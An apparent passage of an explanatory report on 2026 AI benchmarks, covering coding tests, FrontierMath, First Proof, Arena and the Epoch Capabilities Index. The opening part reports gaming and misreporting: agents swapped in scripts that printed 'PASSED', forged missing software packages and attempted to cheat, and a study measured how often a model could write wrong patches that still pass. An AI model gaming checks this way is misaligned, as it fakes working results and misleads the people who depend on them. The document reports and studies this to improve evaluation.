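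The new version also cuts agents off from the internet and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Dan and colleagues used a scripted agent to show that, under the old setup, an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and the grader would accept it. Real models also cheated. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling sometimes forged a software package when they couldn't download it, and grading in a fresh copy exposed the forgery.

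After the repairs, Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). By Press's rule that a benchmark is useless if the best model starts above 80%, the new version was obsolete at launch. Dan and colleagues argue that it is still useful for comparing cheaper models, which scored as low as 87.2%, and for detecting when an agent product gets worse. They also selected a "Hard" set of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on this set range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it can't separate the top four systems.

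Even these scores may be too high, because the fixes were public before the models were trained and the engineers wrote almost no new tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had an AI model try to write wrong patches that would pass. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from the new version, compared with 9 of 112 on DeepSWE and 2 of 62 on Terminal-Bench 4.1. These rates depend on the model used, and on SWE-bench Verified the rate rose from 22% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 58% with Sonnet 5.5. They also measure how often a model can pass with a wrong patch when it is trying to, not how often models submit wrong patches in normal use. On DeepSWE, AI reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches to be wrong.

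### Coding benchmarks in late 2026

No coding benchmark is the accepted standard in late 2026. Developers still report SWE-Bench Pro, but often with their own changes. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper on a model for scientific work, used a test environment altered so that agents couldn't read the answers in the commit history. It also reported results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. That benchmark has the same weakness, as Opus 4.8's 9.1-point drop in Jain's sealed setup shows.

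Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also depend on who runs it. According to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, the best score in September was 61.5% on Scale AI's standard setup, while the best developer-reported score was 89.9%.

Independent evaluators keep changing tests. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists these components since the index began in May 2026:

| From | Writing code | Command-line tasks | Questions about code |
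|---|---|---|---|
| May | SWE-Bench Pro (hard subset) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| June | DeepSWE 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| August | DeepSWE 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| September | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| October | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA |
| November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA |

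Terminal-Bench comes closest to staying constant, but the index has used four versions of it in seven months. The index dropped DeepSWE after about four months, despite its low error rates in Datacurve's comparison.

FrontierCode, which replaced SWE-Bench Pro, comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The maintainers of each open-source project select its tasks, and grading is based on whether they would accept the change. An attempt scores zero if it fails an essential check and 70% to 100% otherwise, depending on how many lesser checks it meets. Agents can use the internet, but they also get zero if a scanner or an LLM judge finds that they looked up the original fix. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* claims 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily check this because the tasks are private.

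Other designers are making tasks much longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and agents process an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but they tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts. Because there are only 20 tasks, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

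## FrontierMath: who owns the test and who can check the answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. The problems were unpublished, so models couldn't find the answers on the web, and a program could grade the models' answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for them and could see most of the solutions. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. Three months later the best model scored 98% on the hardest part, and evaluators were already testing models on problems that nobody had solved.

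### How Epoch AI built the benchmark

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Each answer must be an integer or another object, such as a matrix, that software can compare with the stored solution. Reviewers looked for shortcuts to keep the chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics below 1%.

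Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 added 50 research-level problems. A mathematician who wrote for Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that contributors had to invent problems a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Each answer had to be a single exact number, however abstract the question.

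This rule makes automatic grading possible, but research mathematicians mostly write proofs, which the grader doesn't check. A model that guesses the answer from a pattern gets the same point as one that proves the result. Models can also find a shorter route than the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

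Epoch AI's standard setup gives a model up to one million tokens per problem to reason and run Python code. The model then submits a short program that must produce the answer within 30 seconds. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems. Experts had reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

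OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support around the same time, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. After contributors and others complained, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problem statements and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but many never heard this. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more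 open with them.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. But a company that can run a test whenever it likes can benefit without training on it, by comparing many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. That tends to raise the score more than the underlying ability, and OpenAI's competitors couldn't do the same.

The held-out set was meant to check scores independently, but Epoch AI was still preparing it when o3 came out. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't "vouch for it" yet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

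The best published comparison uses GPT-5.4 Pro's results from 2026. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it didn't have. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it hadn't. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The results show no sign of a large advantage from OpenAI's access, but with only 53 held-out problems, the 10-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so an advantage of 10 or even 20 points could go unnoticed.

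### Why OpenAI's scores were higher

The announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own run of o3-mini scored 11%, close to the lower figure, according to a comment from its staff on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The commenter doubted that anyone outside OpenAI could get the higher score from the public model.

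Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, it may have used more computation, and it tested on an earlier version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The change of version probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. A model that scored 25% on the 180 problems solved 45 of them. If all 180 were among the 290 and the model solved none of the other 110, it would still score 15.5%.

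More computation can easily make up the rest. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a certain problem in 30% of its attempts. It tries ten times and submits its most common answer. If the wrong answers are all different, which is plausible when answers are large numbers, two correct attempts are enough to win the vote. The chance of getting at least two is

1 − 0.7^10 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 0.85

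On problems like this one, voting raises the score from 30% to 85% without any change to the model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company used voting. Token budgets also limited models in Epoch AI's own runs. Models increasingly ran out of tokens before finishing, so Epoch gave them ten times as many in November 2025.

### Scores and corrections

The table lists the top scores from the launch to GPT-6 Astra. "v2" marks scores on the corrected problems from June 2026. Most of the results come from Epoch AI, some of them as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* and *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). OpenAI reported the last score itself in *GPT-6 Astra*.

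| Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | early v1 | under 2% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | v1 | | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | v1 | 50% | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician | v1 | | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | v2 | | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v2 | | 98% |

The AI co-mathematician is a Google system that calls models many times. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. But the developers set no limit on the system's tokens or model calls, which means its 48% score isn't comparable with scores from the standard setup.

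The jump from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 is partly due to corrections to the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After human reviewers checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If a third of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to 57% of the sound ones.

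The errors also made the models of 2025 look more limited than they were. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* used many repeated runs to estimate that the models would not solve more than 70% of the problems, however often they retried. But a third of the problems had fatal errors, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 67%. The models also failed some problems without fatal errors, since all the runs together had solved only 57% of the full set.

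The first estimate of the error rate, 1 in 20, was far too low, even though some of the later corrections were probably minor. A second reviewer who doesn't spend the hours or days needed to solve a problem can easily miss a mistake in its solution. By 2026 models could do much of this checking, though only mathematicians could confirm the mistakes they found. In one of the public sample problems, several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the answer key gave the answer to the question the author had meant to ask.

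OpenAI has exclusive access to the FrontierMath problems, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% without it. A high score therefore doesn't require access, although access might still have helped OpenAI earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, missing a single Tier 4 problem, so the benchmark can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

### Unsolved problems with a program as judge

Epoch AI's next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It began as a small pilot and had 50 problems by July 2026. Each comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows the answer in advance.

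This works for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but for a long time nobody could find such a grid. A team of three people and Claude found one in August 2026.

In its own tests, Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem and gives it web search and a command line. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a solution counts towards the headline result only after the verifier has accepted it and a mathematician has then confirmed it.

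The problems in Open Problems are unsolved, so there is no answer key to leak or contain errors, and scores don't have to level off where human ability does. Epoch AI owns Open Problems and sells access to the verifiers. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A company with a verifier can make as many attempts as it likes, which makes comparisons with other developers unfair. But ownership matters less here because a correct solution is still new mathematics.

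But verifiers can be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers wouldn't have identified correct solutions reliably enough, and a third because the counterexample it required might be too large to check. It also removed a problem about hypergraphs, a kind of network, because it judged the problem not notable enough. AI had already solved that problem, and the problem's author had planned to publish the solution. Removing a solved problem makes the remaining list look harder for AI than the original list was.

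Deciding who solved a problem is also hard. When a team using AI settled a question about a symmetry structure called M23, one member said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Epoch AI at first credited the humans. In September 2026 it added a "human + AI" category for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this difficulty by having every model work alone under the same limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. It has 68 questions posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose them as especially interesting and difficult. The model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

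GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the four other models tested solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with bigger budgets brought Astra's total to 5, at a cost of more than $220,000. Much of the difficulty is in writing the proofs in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. The 3% therefore understates how often Astra could find a proof that a mathematician would accept.

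The list also gets shorter as problems are solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Those solutions will end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to compare such models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended. Astra solved none of the remaining 51, so a later model that solved 5 of them would clearly be better, but nobody could say by how much.

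### First Proof: mathematicians as judges

Most research results are proofs that no simple program can check. First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians, tests models on problems that require such proofs. Team member Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the first batch, in February 2026, had ten questions from the members' own research. The members had already solved them but hadn't published the solutions, so unlike Open Problems, First Proof has a human answer for each question. Anyone could try the problems for a week.

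AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems in First Proof's first batch. But there was no formal grading, and some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. In some cases it was also unclear how much a mathematician had guided the model. For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid and Srivastava ran the tests themselves and published referee reports on the solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, by Scientific American's count (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

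The third batch, in October, had stricter rules. Each of five systems had 24 hours and no human help, and the problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts met for two days to grade anonymised answers for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Systems lost points for wrong answers, so giving no answer scored better than giving a wrong one.

According to the First Proof (2026) press release, ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, for about $2,000. Correct proofs were not always well written up. The reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

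ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, which First Proof presents as an improvement. Ten problems are too few to show this, since a score of seven out of ten has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The October problems may also have been easier. However, the gap between nine and zero on the same problems is far too large to be chance.

A larger batch would need more experts. Thirty reviewers working for two days provide 60 days of work for at most 50 solutions (ten problems for each of five systems), or more than a day per solution. First Proof also needs new unpublished problems each time, because it releases everything soon after the test. The project accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but anyone can read the problems, the solutions and the referee reports, so nobody has to trust the owner of a secret test set.

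### What 372 solved problems measure

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. One result lowered the known limit on the work needed to multiply large matrices. Another established a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

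The release shows that a model can do original research across many fields with little guidance, which no FrontierMath score could have shown. The count is much harder to turn into a measure of ability.

The success rate, 372 out of 4,000, is about 9%, but it applies only to the problems OpenAI chose. It would have been higher if the list had included more neglected problems, and probably lower if the problems had been famous ones. The count also gives the Riemann result the same weight as partial progress on a minor question. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell where its abilities end.

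The count also leaves out the computing time spent on failed attempts. Each solution took an average of about three hours of computing. If the model spent as long on each problem it didn't solve, the total was about 32 hours per solution (4,000 × 3 / 372). It is also unclear what the failed attempts looked like. The prompt told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. A model that says it couldn't solve the other 3,600 problems is much more useful than one that writes convincing but wrong proofs for them, but the count would be 372 in both cases. First Proof penalizes wrong answers, so its scores can distinguish between these two models.

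Checking the papers takes far longer than producing them, and many run to more than 100 pages. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 127 of the solved problems, about a third. Lean can verify that a result is true, but not that people can follow the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the solution in the accompanying paper.

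Some mathematicians object to using open problems as tests at all. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that AI companies might close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. A used exam question is easier to replace than a famous open problem, which may have guided research for decades.

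The Erdős benchmark gives a better idea of the unreleased model's strength, because Bloom chose the 68 problems before OpenAI's release. OpenAI's manuscripts account for many of the 17 solved by the end of October, so the model solved at most 25% of the list. Its rate is probably well above Astra's 3%, but Astra had a fixed budget and had to write every proof in Lean. A fair comparison would give both models the same problems under the same limits. OpenAI could make one possible by publishing the full list of 4,000 with the result of each attempt, though the 372 it has already published would soon be useless for testing newer models.

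## Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index: ranking models without one standard test

Two models often can't be compared on the same problems under the same limits, because developers report different benchmarks and a test that was hard for a model in 2023 is usually too easy for one in 2026. Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rank models without requiring a shared test. Arena collects people's votes on pairs of answers, while the ECI combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks into one number per model.

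### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, a website that grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By July 2026, its text leaderboard had 7.15 million votes on 369 models, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026).

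Ranking models by their average win rate would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also works for sports rankings. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. In early July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,509 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,481. With a 28-point gap, voters should prefer Fable 5 in 1/(1 + 10^(−28/400)), or 54%, of its contests with GPT-5.5, excluding ties. A 100-point gap would raise that to 64%.

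Ranks make small score differences look larger. OpenAI's best model was only 10th on 7 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, but the top ten models were within about 30 points of each other. Measuring the gap between two similar models to within 10 points would take about 4,600 votes if they faced only each other.

The formula can also compare models that voters have never seen side by side, because the odds multiply. If A beats B in two votes out of three (odds of 2 to 1) and B beats C equally often, the predicted odds of A beating C are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. This works only if voters' preferences rank the models in a single order, which they may not do if one model is better at conversation and another at code.

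Arena has no answer key or maximum score, but voters choose the answer they like, which isn't always the correct one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can also overfit their models to the formats and topics popular on the site.

### The best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the main critique of Arena, examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests.

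"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 private variants. It had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

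Choosing the highest score creates an upward bias even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose there are 27 such variants, and random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points affects each rating. On average, the highest rating will be about 2 standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true value. With 2 variants the bias is about 6 points, and with 10 it is about 15. In July 2026, a 20-point bias would have been two-thirds of the spread across the top ten.

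Noise of 10 points is realistic for an Arena rating. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 or 11.

Arena could remove this bias by discarding the private votes and rating the chosen variant again after its release. But developers would still benefit from choosing between variants that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that probably reflects a real preference among voters rather than chance. A developer that can enter only one version has to guess which one voters will prefer.

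Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from simulations in which the variants differed in quality. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The 100-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the 50-point gain about 27. The 38-point gap between the two real variants fits the smaller standard deviation better, though a single pair is weak evidence.

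### Unequal access to Arena's data

A developer that serves its own model to Arena can see every prompt visitors send to the model and use those prompts for training. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while all 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

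To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of training examples. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. If human voters judged the same way, the model's Arena rating would rise by about 200 points. The data helped little on other tasks, so a developer could climb the leaderboard without making its model much better in general. Companies that already train on similar conversations would probably gain less than the test model did.

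Arena published its rules in December 2024, partly in response to Cohere's questions, and promised to show models at a consistent rate. But in early 2025, some Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest rate for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. These removals make the ratings less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry model needs enough contests to link every model to the others, and a model that left early has faced only old opponents.

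Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting people try a model anonymously before release. They recommend that Arena publish every score, limit private variants to perhaps three at a time, and retire open and closed models at equal rates. Publishing every score would matter most, because readers could then correct for the number of attempts.

### One scale for many benchmarks

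The ECI needs no voters, because Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark scores that already exist. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here *C* is the model's ability (its ECI), and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

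A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that designers can use a thousand questions of equal difficulty to measure a narrow range of ability precisely, or a thousand of mixed difficulty to cover a wide range with noisier results at each level.

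Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work, and described it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### Linking a new benchmark to old ones

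Models that took both an old and a new benchmark connect the two. To see how, rearrange the formula to get the ability that a score *s* implies:

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. Models A and B take both the old benchmark and a new one, and model C takes only the new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | Implied ability | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
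| A | 50% | 140 | 12% |
| B | 73% | 150 | 27% |
| C | not tested | to be found | 50% |

On the new benchmark, ln(s/(1 − s)) is about −2 for A and −1 for B. B's ability is 10 points higher than A's, so the slope is again 0.1. At that slope, a value of −1 puts B 10 points below the new benchmark's difficulty, which must be 160. Model C scores 50%, so its ability equals that difficulty, 160, even though C was never run on the old test.

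These links weaken when models score near 100% on the old test. If A and B scored 97% and 98%, that one-point difference would imply an ability gap of about 4 ECI points, compared with 0.4 for a one-point difference near 50%. A couple of faulty questions could produce that 4-point gap. If A and B tied, the old test would imply that they had equal ability, so their different scores on the new test could no longer determine its slope.

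Epoch AI reduces this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The best models of late 2026 score above 90% on GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so those scores don't count toward the four. Since November 2026, the ECI has also used a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible values. Under this method, a score of 97.5% leaves a model's ability about three times as uncertain as a score of 50% does.

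Very hard benchmarks have a similar problem at the bottom of the curve. When few models do well on a test, most scores fall where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method therefore overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Faulty answer keys add to this problem. If errors in the answer key limited a perfect model to 67% on the first version of FrontierMath, the formula, with a slope of 0.1, would place that model just 7 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

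Combining many benchmarks partly cancels out the errors specific to each one, but not a bias they all share. Suppose developers train a model on problems that resemble every coding and mathematics benchmark, raising its scores from 50% to 60% on all of them. With slopes of 0.1, the model's ECI rises by 4 points, and adding more tests of the same kind would only make the figure look more certain. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than others.

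The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. The assumption fits people even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but near chance on questions like GPQA's, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't produce both patterns, so the post proposes four separate skills.

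This matters less for large differences between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the ECI as its measure of capability. The results for its first two hypotheses were in the same direction when it used Artificial Analysis' index instead, though that index covered only 55% of the papers.

Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 61 points, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The ECI ranked them in the opposite order, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

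### Has progress sped up?

Because the ECI covers several years, people have used it to argue that AI progress is accelerating. In early 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* cited the ECI as a check on whether the length of coding tasks that models can complete was growing faster. According to the essay, ECI progress became about twice as fast in early 2024.

Epoch AI examined the question more carefully in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML showed no acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning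 models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The three measures that show faster progress are not independent. All of them draw heavily on programming and mathematics, and some FrontierMath results count in both the ECI and the mathematics index. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. WeirdML also involves code, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in the rate of progress.

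Estimates of the size of the acceleration also depend on when it is supposed to have started. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three estimates from it:

| Start of the faster trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
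| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Every choice shows faster progress, but the highest ratio is more than twice the lowest. The highest relies on the shortest stretch of data, and Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. thezvi reports that in November METR estimated a ratio of 1.9 using newer data from the same index, including unreleased models. thezvi thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos and no other change.

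All these estimates assume the trend changed at one moment. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be gradual, which would take different methods to detect.

A deeper objection is to Epoch AI's description of the scale as linear, which means that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That description assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. One could stretch the top of the scale and reshape the curves for hard benchmarks to match. The new version would fit the scores equally well, but a steady rise on the old scale would become an accelerating one. The scores alone can't show which scale is right, so any claim about acceleration needs evidence from outside the index, such as the time people need for the same tasks.

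A high ECI also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two models with the highest ECI.

### Artificial Analysis' changing index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is simpler than the ECI. It is a weighted average of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself under standard conditions, so developers can't choose which results to report.

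One of the nine, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and counts for 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis has a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare pairs of submissions, instead of using a single judge, because these models are judging their own rivals. It converts the results into ratings with an extended Bradley–Terry model, then subtracts 500 from the combined rating and divides the result by 2,000, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 5% of 15 points, or 0.75 points, to the index.

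A plain average of test scores stays informative only if the tests aren't saturated, so Artificial Analysis keeps replacing them. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. An August update to the grading models raised scores slightly, and Artificial Analysis (2026) then listed Claude Opus 5 at 63, two points above its launch score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond because it was saturated.

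Version 5 followed at the end of October. For the first time, 60% of the weight came from tests with private questions or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Its predecessor scored 63, but on easier tests, so the two scores can't be compared.

The change also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer was about to release its weights, scored 46. IT之家 says the gap widened because private questions removed gains from training on public ones. This is plausible and fits Epoch AI's suspicion about open-weight models, but the tests also changed. HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis doesn't list as private, has a weight of 10%. Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi 37%, which accounts for 3.1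 of the 12 points.

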